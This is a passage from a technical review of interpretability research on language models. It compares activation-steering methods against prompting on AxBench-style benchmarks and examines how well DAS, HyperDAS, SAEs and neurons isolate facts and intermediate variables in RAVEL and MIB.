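| HyperSteer | Yes | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | Yes | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

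Prompting's two scores for each model again differ only because the lists of concepts do.

### How new are the held-out concepts?

The held-out scores in the table come from different sets of concepts. Sun and colleagues tested prompting and HyperSteer on 500 concepts that HyperSteer had not trained on. Jin and colleagues say that list isn't public, so they withheld 500 concepts chosen at random from the same collection of about 16,000. They tested FLAS on 100 of these and copied the prompting and HyperSteer scores from Sun and colleagues.

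On the 2B model, this difference is unlikely to matter. Jin and colleagues also ran FLAS on all 500 of their withheld concepts, where it scored 1.003. They estimate that a random sample of 100 would normally score within about 0.04 of that, a margin much smaller than FLAS's 0.253 lead over prompting. On the 9B model, the lead is only 0.022, which a different draw of concepts could easily produce, so it is safest to treat that result as a tie. FLAS also had up to 256 tokens to mention the concept, twice AxBench's usual limit. But it used one fixed strength for every concept, while AxBench chooses the best strength for each.

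Jin and colleagues also report a held-out score of 0.960 for FLAS on Qwen3-4B. They compare it with the prompting score for Gemma-2-2B, so this comparison doesn't show whether FLAS beats prompting on Qwen.

A randomly withheld label may also be very similar to one that stayed in training, since many SAE latents respond to similar things. For example, Sun and colleagues list "instances of specific time references or moments within the text" as a held-out concept, and Jin and colleagues print an example for "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". Either label would hardly be new to a network trained on the other. Neither paper measures how close the held-out concepts are to the training ones.

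On the 2B model, FLAS scored only 0.010 lower on held-out concepts than on trained ones, which could mean that it generalises very well or that the held-out concepts are hardly new. FLAS also improved with more training data, overtaking prompting somewhere between 1,862 and 5,458 training concepts. This fits both explanations, because adding concepts gives the network more to learn from but also makes it more likely that a random new concept is similar to one in training. A stricter test would withhold whole families of concepts, such as everything to do with time or programming.

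The outputs also show a weakness in the score. To illustrate an advantage of FLAS, Jin and colleagues chose an example in which the user asks why stars are harder to see in cities and the concept is "numerical references or identifiers". The prompted model gives an ordinary explanation with no numbers and scores 0. With FLAS, the model writes that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the sky, mentions $1,200 in environmental damage, and scores 1.2. The figures seem to be invented, but none of AxBench's three ratings measures whether an answer is true.

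*MetaSteer* (September 2026) reports beating prompting on unseen concepts for six models. It trains one set of small additions to a model's attention weights, using preferences pooled across many concepts. Because these additions are the same for every concept, the concept apparently has to reach the model through its input, much as in prompting. The method may be closer to teaching a model to follow such prompts than to steering its activations. On Gemma-2-2B, MetaSteer scored 1.51 and prompting scored 1.05. These scores look much higher than those above because they are harmonic means of average ratings, and calculating in that order is more lenient than AxBench's method. MetaSteer scored higher overall but was less relevant to the instructions, with an average instruction rating of 1.47 compared with 1.77 for prompting.

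### Counting the side effects

SteerScope (Yang et al., October 2026) compares 23 methods, including PSR, RePS, HyperSteer and FLAS, on both Gemma-2 models. Eleven of its 15 metrics measure side effects.

Besides knowledge, mathematics, social bias and jailbreaks, the side-effect measures cover language understanding, formatting instructions, truthfulness, refusals of harmless requests, and AxBench's instruction and fluency ratings. For each measure, Yang and colleagues calculate:

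damage = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale

The composite is the equally weighted average of the 11 results, with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. Suppose steering lowers the instruction rating from 1.8 to 1.4, on a scale of 0 to 2, and raises the success rate of jailbreaks from 10% to 20%. The damage is 0.2 on the first measure (0.4 out of 2) and 0.1 on the second. If the other nine measures don't change, the composite is 0.3/11, or about 0.03.

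At its best overall strength, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. In a smaller sample of concepts, losses in instruction following and fluency seem to account for only about a quarter of the 2B composite, so most of the damage was to abilities that AxBench doesn't test. This explains how A-PSR can beat prompting on AxBench but not here.

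A-PSR still gets more of the concept into the text than prompting does, and users can increase its strength, which they can't do with a fixed prompt. Someone who needs the concept to be very prominent might accept the extra damage.

Equal weighting is somewhat arbitrary, since few users care as much about grammar as about jailbreaks. Prompting stayed unbeaten under nearly all the random weightings mentioned earlier, but when Yang and colleagues favoured weightings concentrated on a few measures, it stayed unbeaten under 89% of them on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. A user with one or two overriding concerns might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting on both counts. The measures also rank methods differently. False refusals, in particular, had weak or negative correlations with most of the other measures, and averaging hides this.

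SteerScope doesn't test held-out concepts, because every method was trained on the concepts it was tested on. HyperSteer and FLAS were also trained on only 500 concepts instead of about 16,000, and HyperSteer's network had four layers, compared with 22 or more in the original. Their results in SteerScope may not apply to the full versions.

### When the request is in another language

To score SteerScope's test in four other languages, Yang and colleagues measured how much a method improved the AxBench score over the unsteered model in each language. They then divided the average improvement in the four languages by the improvement in English. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts:

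| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Instruction loss, English | Instruction loss, other languages | Share of overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 1.029 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 1.339 | 0.484 | 0.585 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.343 | 0.721 | 57% |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.893 | 0.479 | 0.820 | 57% |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.465 | 0.671 | 0.572 | 43% |

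In other languages, RePS and HyperSteer still added the concept to the text, but their answers followed the request less closely. FLAS mostly stopped adding the concept. This may be because FLAS computes the whole edit from the current activation, and activations on Chinese or Korean text may be unlike any it was trained on. A-PSR also uses the activation, but only to set the strength of an edit in a fixed direction, and it kept nearly all of its gain.

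FLAS lost more than half of its advantage in this test, even though the concepts were familiar and only the language was new. Its strong scores on held-out concepts don't guarantee that it works on other kinds of unfamiliar input. A version trained on far more concepts might do better, although more English data may not help much with Korean.

### Concepts with many members

Appapogu and colleagues released MAxBench in September 2026 and used it to compare ten methods on six concepts and four models. A method whose outputs mention dogs and no other animals can get full marks for the concept "animals" on AxBench, but not on MAxBench.

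Most of the methods look for an affine subspace, a flat region that need not pass through zero:

p = Lq + b

The offset b is the average activation for the concept, the columns of L are directions in which its members differ, and q is a short list of coordinates. For "animals", b would be something like the average animal, and changing q would move the point towards a lion or a sparrow. The benchmark draws q at random from a normal distribution and moves the model's activation part of the way to the resulting point:

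h′ = (1 − α)h + αp

The push weakens as the model writes, so that it affects the choice of topic without ruining the rest of the answer.

AxBench's concept rating measures exclusivity. To measure completeness, a language model lists the animals in the outputs and sorts them into categories such as mammals and birds. The diversity score is the sum of two normalised entropies, one for individual animals and one for categories. Entropy is zero if every output mentions the same animal and highest if the mentions are spread evenly. The final score is the harmonic mean of diversity and AxBench's three ratings, so it also runs from 0 to 2.

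On Gemma-3-1B, the affine methods averaged between 1.54 and 1.59 across the six concepts. DiffMean with a single direction scored 1.04, a set of SAE directions 0.99, and ReFT-r1 0.68. Much of the difference came from the offset, since random points scattered around the concept's average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39. This method did much worse on the other three models, so the directions matter more there.

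The comparison probably puts single directions at a disadvantage. They have no offset, so the sampling formula, taken literally, would draw from a normal distribution centred on zero and push the model away from animals half the time. The comparison also moves the activation towards a point, whereas the usual practice is to add a vector. Appapogu and colleagues tried adding a vector and found that the outputs often covered only a few members of the concept. This result supports their conclusion about completeness more than their conclusion about steering in general.

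Prompting scored only 0.98 on Gemma-3-1B, mainly because such a small model often failed to mention the concept when asked. Appapogu and colleagues write that prompting outperformed all the other methods on the larger models, but one method beat it for days of the week on Gemma-3-27B. This method used points from a smooth closed curve fitted through the average activation for each day, and it scored 1.93, compared with 1.87 for prompting. It needed examples of all seven days to beat prompting, and its score fell to 1.84 when some were missing.

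MAxBench shows some generalisation within a concept, though it doesn't test held-out concepts. On Gemma-3-1B, the best affine methods produced about 72 mentions of animals that were absent from their training data, while ReFT-r1 produced about six. The model already represents many animals, so a method only has to steer its activations to the right region for animals outside the method's training data to appear.

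## Can a method change one fact about a city and leave the others alone?

The best method can often do this, but not reliably. In the first RAVEL results, from 2024, it made Llama2-7B place an unfamiliar city in another city's country about two-thirds of the time, while the model's answers about the city's other attributes, such as its language, stayed correct about 83% of the time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored about the same as making no change to the model. Later methods score higher, but they are more powerful, so it is harder to tell whether they find the model's own representation of a fact or construct a new one.

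### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers five types of entity, with 23 attributes in all:

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 100 |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 60 |
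| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, color, size, texture | 60 |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 50 |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that depend on each other to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, and its timezone makes its country easier to guess. Latitude and longitude are much less related, but both are numbers in a similar range.

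Some templates are ordinary sentences, and others are fragments of JSON, a data format, that stop just before the answer. The prompts that only mention an entity, such as "Tokyo is a large city", come from Wikipedia. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate, including 800 cities and 90 city templates. On the prompts they kept, the model's accuracy was 94% to 97%, depending on the entity type.

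### One swap and three scores

All the methods intervene on the activation at the last token of the entity's name, where the model has probably gathered what it knows about the entity. Suppose this activation has three numbers: (5, 0, 1) for Paris and (4, 7, 2) for Tokyo. A method proposes that the country lies along the direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The reading along w is 3 for Paris and 8 for Tokyo. To give Paris the country of Tokyo, the researcher moves the Paris activation along w until its reading is 8:

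h′ = (5, 0, 1) + (8 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (8, 4, 1)

Suppose the language lies along (0.8, −0.6, 0), perpendicular to w. The reading in that direction is 4 for Paris and −1 for Tokyo, and the Paris reading is still 4 after the swap. The model should therefore complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

Copying individual numbers from Tokyo's activation would not change one fact alone, because both facts depend on the first two numbers. Copying only the second gives (5, 7, 1), with a country reading of 8.6 and a language reading of −0.2, both now close to Tokyo's.

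RAVEL scores each attribute in three ways:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the model gives Tokyo's answer to a prompt about the target attribute.
- **Isolation** is the share of swaps after which it still gives Paris's answer to a prompt about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.
- **Disentangle** is the average of the cause and isolation scores.

A disentangle score of 50% is poor, because a method that changes nothing would score about 48%. Its isolation score would be about 95%, since the model already answers about 95% of the prompts correctly, and its cause score would be near zero. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports that even swapping a random subspace scores 50% to 62% on the adapted version of RAVEL in MIB.

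A perfect score may also be impossible. When a method changes Paris's country to Japan, the city's continent is supposed to remain Europe. If the model works out the continent from the country, no method can change one without the other. Huang and colleagues accept this and treat such failures as information about how the model organizes its knowledge.

### How distributed alignment search works

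Distributed alignment search (DAS) comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It finds directions like w by trying swaps and correcting its mistakes:

1. Start with k random directions, all at right angles to each other.
2. Run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and record the k readings.
3. Run it on "Paris is in the country of", replace the k readings with Tokyo's, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.
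4. Check how much probability the model now gives to the counterfactual answer, "Japan".
5. Adjust the directions to raise that probability, and repeat with other pairs of cities. The model's own weights stay fixed.

If the k directions are the rows of a matrix W, the swap and the loss are:

h′ = h_Paris + Wᵀ(W h_Tokyo − W h_Paris)

loss_cause = −log P("Japan" | "Paris is in the country of"; h′)

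The original version learns a rotation of the whole activation, swaps the first k numbers after rotating, and rotates it back. Huang and colleagues learn only the k directions, which produces the same kind of swap with much less computation. They tried k from 32 to 2,048, out of 4,096 dimensions. Larger values of k generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. DAS found subspaces for the two comparisons, and swapping them had the predicted effect up to 100% of the time on the training data. A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%.

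A second experiment showed how a perfect score can mislead. DAS found a subspace in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to represent whether one word's meaning entails another's, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues could split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that only encoded the identities of the words. A "country" subspace could likewise encode only that the city is Tokyo. Swapping it would change the country, but also the language and every other fact about the city. RAVEL's isolation score is designed to detect these unwanted changes.

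Ordinary DAS has no reason to avoid such subspaces, because its loss only rewards changing the target. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with RAVEL, adds a loss for each attribute that should stay the same:

loss = loss_cause + average over other attributes of [−log P(original answer; h′)]

With the country as the target, one of the added losses rewards the model for still answering "French" after the swap. The two halves of the loss correspond to the two halves of the disentangle score, so the method trains on nearly what the benchmark measures. Researchers can also change the balance between the two halves. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, used five training pairs about the target, language, for every pair about another attribute.

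### The 2024 results

The table shows disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, averaged over the five entity types:

| Method | New entities | New contexts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% | +1.0 |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% | +0.4 |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% | +1.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% | −2.1 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2% | 49.8% | +2.4 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7% | 53.9% | −0.2 |
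| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% | −0.8 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% | −5.5 |

The adversarial probe is trained to find a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. The neuron mask is trained on swaps, as DAS is, but it can only select which individual numbers to copy.

The four methods that train on swaps do best on new entities. The adversarial probe does slightly better than the single-task neuron mask on new contexts, but DAS beats both. PCA and SAE scores are no better or barely better than the scores of a method that changes nothing.

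Multi-task DAS differs from DAS mainly in how often it changes other attributes. On new cities, DAS changed the country in 84% of swaps but kept the other attributes in only 30% of tests. Multi-task DAS changed the country less often, at 66%, but kept the other attributes in 83% of tests. The SAE changed the country in 70% of swaps but kept the other attributes in only 40% of tests. When the target was one of the other five city attributes, the SAE rarely changed it, with cause scores between 5% for language and 21% for longitude.

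This SAE was at some disadvantage. Huang and colleagues trained it on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type, and errors in its reconstruction of an activation carried over into the swap. They also chose its latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute, but as in the steering tests, a latent that reliably responds to a fact may not affect what the model writes about it.

Some pairs of attributes, including country and language, and latitude and longitude, were hard for every supervised method to separate. Language and continent were easier to separate. Some of the overlap may come from the form of the answers. Many timezone names begin with a continent, as in "Europe/Moscow", so changing the continent can easily change the timezone too.

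The attributes also seem to separate gradually across the model's layers. With multi-task DAS, the cause score for country was already fairly high at layer 8, but the isolation score rose from about 50% there to 80% at layer 16.

### What new entities cost

Huang and colleagues don't report scores on the training data, so the table can't show how much lower the held-out scores are. But it does show that multi-task DAS scores 5.5 points lower on new entities than on new contexts. For the other methods, the gap is less than three points in either direction, though several of them score too low to fall much.

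The 5.5-point average covers large differences between types of entity. On physical objects, multi-task DAS fell from 73.4% on new contexts to 60.9% on new entities, and on Nobel laureates it fell from 69.2% to 60.8%. On cities it did slightly better with new entities, scoring 73.4% compared with 70.6% on new contexts. Much of this gain comes from the language attribute, where the method's cause score was 52% on new cities but only 20% in new contexts.

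On new verbs, multi-task DAS had an average cause score of only 9%, so it mostly left the model's answers unchanged. Its disentangle score was still 49.5% because its isolation score was 90%. Ordinary DAS had a slightly higher disentangle score of 51.8%.

Probe accuracy helps explain why new entities can be harder. At layer 7, linear probes predicted practically every attribute perfectly when the entities were familiar and only the contexts were new. The results were very different for new entities:

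| Attribute | Probe accuracy on new entities |
|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 96% |
| Country of a city | 78% |
| Language of a city | 60% |
| Longitude of a city | 13% |
| Birth year of a laureate | 1% |
| Past tense of a verb | 0% |

A probe can succeed on new contexts by memorizing each city's country, without finding anything that cities in the same country share, but this doesn't work for new cities. The result for verbs is partly an artefact, because nearly every verb has its own past tense. A probe that chooses among answers from its training data therefore can't give the right one for a new verb. A swap can in principle succeed, because the new verb's own activation supplies the answer.

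High scores on new contexts are therefore weaker evidence that a method has found how the model represents "country" in general. Some later work has the same limitation because it also doesn't hold out entities.

### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 small

The SAE in the RAVEL paper differed from DAS both in its directions and in how Huang and colleagues chose among them. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, largely removed the second difference. They trained a mask on swaps to select from neurons, SAE latents or DAS directions. For each feature, the mask learns a number m between 0 and 1:

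f = (1 − m) × f_Paris + m × f_Tokyo

Training gradually pushes m towards 0 or 1, so the feature ends up either staying the same or taking Tokyo's value.

They tested only two attributes, country and continent. GPT-2 small is an early and weak model, so they put five examples in each prompt and kept the 40 cities with single-token names for which it knew both answers. These are the disentangle scores:

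| Features | Layer 1, changing country | Layer 1, changing continent | Layer 5, changing country | Layer 5, changing continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Neurons | 71% | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| OpenAI SAE | 73% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| Bloom SAE | 43% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54% | 52% | 44% | 39% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 59% | 57% | 44% | 40% |

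Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons, and no SAE came close to DAS. The high DAS scores show that the activations contain directions that separate the two facts, and an SAE with suitable latents could have used those directions.

Much of the damage came from reconstruction. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced layer 1 activations with the Bloom SAE's reconstructions, without swapping anything, the model kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities. With the OpenAI SAE, it kept 95%. One of the Apollo SAEs left the model with 1% of its knowledge of countries, which is hard to reconcile with the 86% success rate of country swaps through the same SAE.

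Matching the neurons may not be much of an achievement either. To change the country at layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons, which changed the country in 96% of tests but preserved the continent in only 46%. To change the continent, it copied 12%, which preserved the country in 97% of tests but changed the continent in only 48%. This looks like copying almost everything in one case and very little in the other. The 1,600 swaps for each target apparently include every pairing of the 40 cities. When both cities are on the same continent, the continent answer is correct whether or not the method separates the two facts, so the neuron scores may reflect little separation.

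Chaudhary and Geiger also made the test easier by splitting the pairs at random, so the same cities appeared in training and testing. They did this to give the SAEs the best chance of success, which makes the poor SAE results more convincing but the DAS scores less impressive.

Newer SAEs on larger models seem to do better. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a score of 0.72 for one set of Gemma-2-2B SAEs, with cause at 0.70 and isolation at 0.74. These scores are from SAEBench's adapted version of RAVEL, which also trains a mask over latents. The models and test data differ too much for a direct comparison with the GPT-2 scores.

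### HyperDAS and the risk of adding information

DAS needs someone to choose the token in advance and a separate run for each attribute. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network, which takes a description such as "the country of a city" along with the model's activations on both prompts. This network picks which tokens to pair, for example the end of "Vienna" with "Paris", and then computes a subspace for the attribute by reflecting a shared set of directions, which keeps them at right angles to each other. The swap works as in DAS.

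| Method, on Llama3-8B | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Disentangle, all five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8% | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| HyperDAS | 70.8% | 93.9% | 84.7% |
| HyperDAS, one network for all types | 58.8% | 90.5% | 80.7% |
| Symmetric HyperDAS | 76.9% | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one network for all types | 16.8% | 94.7% | 54.8% |

HyperDAS beat multi-task DAS by almost nine points, with about 2.4 times as much training computation. The test prompts were new, but the training data included all 3,552 cities, so these results don't show how well HyperDAS works on cities it wasn't trained on.

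Sun, Huang and colleagues worry that a method as powerful as HyperDAS might inject new information into the model instead of revealing what is there. They found one shortcut it could take. Suppose the target is latitude and the prompt asks for the country of Vienna. If HyperDAS's network has access to the question, it can detect that the two attributes differ and make no swap. Isolation is then perfect, even if latitude and country share a single subspace. To prevent this, they hid the part of the prompt that names the attribute, and everything after it, from the network.

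During training, the network can take a second shortcut by blending activations from several tokens. In one comparison, three versions all scored about 94% with blending allowed. When the researchers limited each token to one partner at most, as in the final test, the version with no penalty on multiple pairings did poorly and the version with too large a penalty failed entirely.

If a fact has a definite place in the activations, reading it from one prompt and writing it into another should involve the same place. Symmetric HyperDAS encourages this, but it scored only 0.9 points above multi-task DAS. Most of its loss relative to ordinary HyperDAS came from verbs, where its cause score was 42% rather than 93%. On cities, it did slightly better than the ordinary version.

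For cities with three-token names, ordinary HyperDAS usually read from the last token but wrote to the second-last. This suggests that HyperDAS sometimes inserts an answer at a convenient place rather than where the model normally stores it. It doesn't prove that the method invented something the model lacks, because later layers could still use the change from the second-last token.

The same risk exists with simpler methods. Combining part of a real Tokyo activation with the rest of the Paris activation may produce one that no real prompt would. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subspace made of two directions. One varies with the fact but has no effect on the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Swapping the subspace uses the first direction to activate the second, so the answer changes through a route the model doesn't normally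 use.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a method with no limits on how it transforms activations can match any algorithm to any network. Its experiments produced nearly perfect swap results even on randomly initialised networks. The learned transformations still worked on unseen test data, so held-out data may not reveal the problem.

DAS and HyperDAS are much more limited because each swap uses a linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on random networks, and it couldn't beat chance on small networks. It began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, presumably because it then had many more random directions to search, so running HyperDAS on a randomly initialised model would be a useful control.

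### Do concepts found one at a time stay apart?

Multi-task DAS and HyperDAS train on examples that show which facts must stay fixed. Researchers often have no such examples, so they look for a latent for each concept separately and hope that it affects nothing else. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents affect only their own concept, using four properties of sentences: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area.

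The researchers generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar, so they knew all four properties of every sentence. They could also make two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often to test whether a method could still separate them. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared the SAEs with probes.

The SAEs separated the properties well on measures based on prediction. Most latents helped predict only one property, although predicting a property as well as possible usually took about ten latents. Probes correlated better with the properties than SAE latents did, unless two properties almost always occurred together in training.

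Mueller, Lee and colleagues then steered with the latent that correlated best with each value of a property, such as positive sentiment. They used a probe on the model's final layer to measure how each value changed, and calculated:

selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in values of the other properties|

For standard SAEs, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.31. At 0.29, the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. That total covers seven to nine other values, so each changes by a little under half as much as the target on average. Top-K SAEs did better, with averages between 0.45 and 0.84. Some individual latents were much more selective than these averages.

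The side effects occur because each latent affects several properties by itself, not because latents interfere with each other. Suppose steering towards positive sentiment raises the score for science by 1, and steering towards science raises it by 4. If the two latents don't interact, steering with both should raise it by 5. The researchers found that such sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly. So evidence that two latents don't interact doesn't show that either one changes only its own concept.

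This result has some limits as evidence about SAEs in general. The sentences were much simpler than ordinary text, and the researchers measured the effect with a probe instead of reading what the model wrote. They also set each latent to five times its highest value in the training data, which may push the model into unusual states and increase the side effects. They chose the latents that best detected a property, and they note that different latents may control what the model writes. RAVEL avoids artificially large values by using values from real prompts, but making a swap selective still required training on the facts that were supposed to stay fixed.

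## Do sparse autoencoder features locate a model's intermediate variables better than single neurons?

So far, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features haven't located intermediate variables better than neurons. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller and colleagues compared the two on 16 combinations of task, variable and model. They defined a neuron as one of the numbers in an activation, and a method could use any group of neurons or SAE features. When scores were averaged over a model's layers, SAE features tied with neurons on one combination and did worse on the other 15. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions, beat both, but its lead is harder to interpret because researchers train it on nearly the same quantity that they score.

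### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

RAVEL covers facts that a model has memorised about an entity. MIB, which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025 and presented at the ICML conference that July, mostly covers steps in a calculation. Besides arithmetic and the sentences about Mary and John, it has two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, the prompt states the colour of an object, so the model only has to pick the right letter. The second, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), consists of school science questions, so researchers can look for the same variables in a task that also requires knowledge.

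| Task | Training examples | Validation | Each test set | Gemma-2-2B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 83% | 71% |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 65% | 96% |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 43% | 88% |
| Colour questions | 110 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 92% |
| ARC, easy questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 79% | 93% |
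| ARC, hard questions | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 59% | 79% |

The private test set for each task is the same size as the public one. For the Mary and John sentences, Mueller and colleagues gave each of the four sets its own names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The benchmark's two smaller models contribute nothing to the comparison between latents and neurons. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the Mary and John sentences right but at most 10% of anything else. Qwen-2.5 0.5B does well on the colour questions, but its results include no SAE. The comparison therefore relies on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, tested on the colour questions, the easy ARC questions, addition, and an extra set of RAVEL prompts about a city's continent, country and language.

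### Comparing a network with a small program

To test for an intermediate variable, researchers first need a guess about the steps a model takes. Mueller and colleagues write this guess as a causal model, a small program whose intermediate values they can overwrite. For addition, the program is the schoolbook method:

carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9, otherwise 0

leading digits of the answer = first tens digit + second tens digit + carry

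last digit of the answer = last digit of the sum of the ones digits

In the earlier example of 17+25, overwriting the carry with the 0 from 30+47 changes the program's answer from 42 to 32. If the matching swap in the language model also produces 32, that supports the guess. An answer of 42 would mean the swap had no effect, and 77 would mean it had copied the whole sum.

The program for multiple-choice questions has two variables. It first finds the position of the correct option, from one to four, and then looks up the letter at that position. In one pair of prompts, both questions ask for the colour of salmon meat. The first lists "A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink", and the second lists "E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white", so the right answers are D and F. If a swap transfers only the position from the second prompt to the first, the model should answer C, the third option in the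 first list. If it transfers the letter, the model should answer F. An unsuccessful swap leaves the answer at D, so this pair can separate the two variables.

A method has to supply three things: a location in the model, a featurizer, and a choice of features. A featurizer is a function that rewrites an activation as another list of numbers, such as readings along new directions. It has to be reversible, so that researchers can swap some of the features and turn the result back into an activation. The score is:

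score = pairs on which the network and the program give the same answer / all pairs

At each layer, Mueller and colleagues take the highest score among a few chosen token positions. They report the average of these scores across layers and the score at the best layer.

### Five ways to choose what to copy

The simplest baseline, called the full vector, copies the whole activation. Three other methods learn a mask that selects which features to copy, as Chaudhary and Geiger did for GPT-2 small. The features are neurons in the first, principal components (PCA) in the second, and SAE latents in the third. DAS learns a subspace directly. The subspace had 16 dimensions for the carry and the answer position, half of the activation's dimensions for the answer letter, and an eighth for facts about cities.

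This comparison avoids two of the main objections to AxBench. It doesn't use the latents' published labels, so bad labels can't hurt the SAE. Training also chooses latents by the effect of swapping them, which avoids those that respond to a concept but don't influence the output. The masks for neurons and latents are both trained to match the program's answer, so the training goal favors neither.

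### Latents against neurons

The table gives scores in per cent for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer letter, colour questions | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer position, ARC | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
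| Answer letter, ARC | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Carry in addition | 56 (69) | 42 (56) | 39 (56) | 42 (56) | 27 (34) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country of a city | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language of a city | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |

Neurons beat SAE latents by an average of about 10 points on the multiple-choice variables across the two models, and by about 3 points on facts about cities. At the best layers, the latents score one point higher than neurons in two cases, continent and language on Gemma-2. SAE latents beat PCA on 11 of the 16 layer averages.

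The city results are weak evidence either way. Half of the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so a method that changed nothing would score about 50%. The SAE scored 49% for country and 53% for language, which is little or no evidence that it located either fact. The neurons' scores of 53% and 54% are hardly more convincing. DAS scored 75% for continent, well above 50%.

Muratore and Mathis note that each published score comes from a single training run. When they trained their own method three times at one location in Gemma-2, the score varied by about 0.9 points in either direction. Variation of that size couldn't explain a 10-point gap, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

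On the answer position in Gemma-2's colour questions, neurons score higher than the SAE in both versions of Mueller and colleagues' paper. The preprint gives 79% for DAS, 56% for neurons and 48% for the SAE, while the conference version gives 77%, 63% and 51%.

The Mary and John task uses a different score and has no SAE results. Its program predicts how strongly GPT-2 Small prefers the recipient's name to the giver's:

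preference = 0.069 + 2.018 × position signal + 0.687 × name signal

Each signal is normally 1 and becomes −1 after a swap that reverses it, so reversing the name signal should lower the preference by about 1.37. DAS had the smallest errors of the methods tested, but its mean squared error for the name signal was 2.08, or a typical error of about 1.44. That is larger than the effect it was supposed to reproduce, though some of the error may come from the formula itself.

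### Why the SAE does no better

One likely reason is that an SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly. To make the swap reversible, Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error from the first prompt back in. The edit then amounts to:

h′ = h + W_D (m × (f′ − f))

Here h is the activation on the first prompt, f and f′ are the latents on the first and second prompts, m is the mask, and W_D contains the latents' directions. The part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its original value, even if the mask selects every latent. If some of the information about the correct letter is in that part, the swap can't replace it. A mask that selects every neuron copies the whole activation.

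The full-vector results fit this explanation. At the best layer, copying the whole activation beat the SAE on all eight multiple-choice comparisons. For the answer position in Gemma-2's colour questions, it scored 77%, compared with 65% for the SAE. At some layers, a token's activation seems to hold only one of the two variables, because the other is not there yet or is no longer there. Copying the whole activation works well at such a layer, while an SAE loses part of what it should copy.

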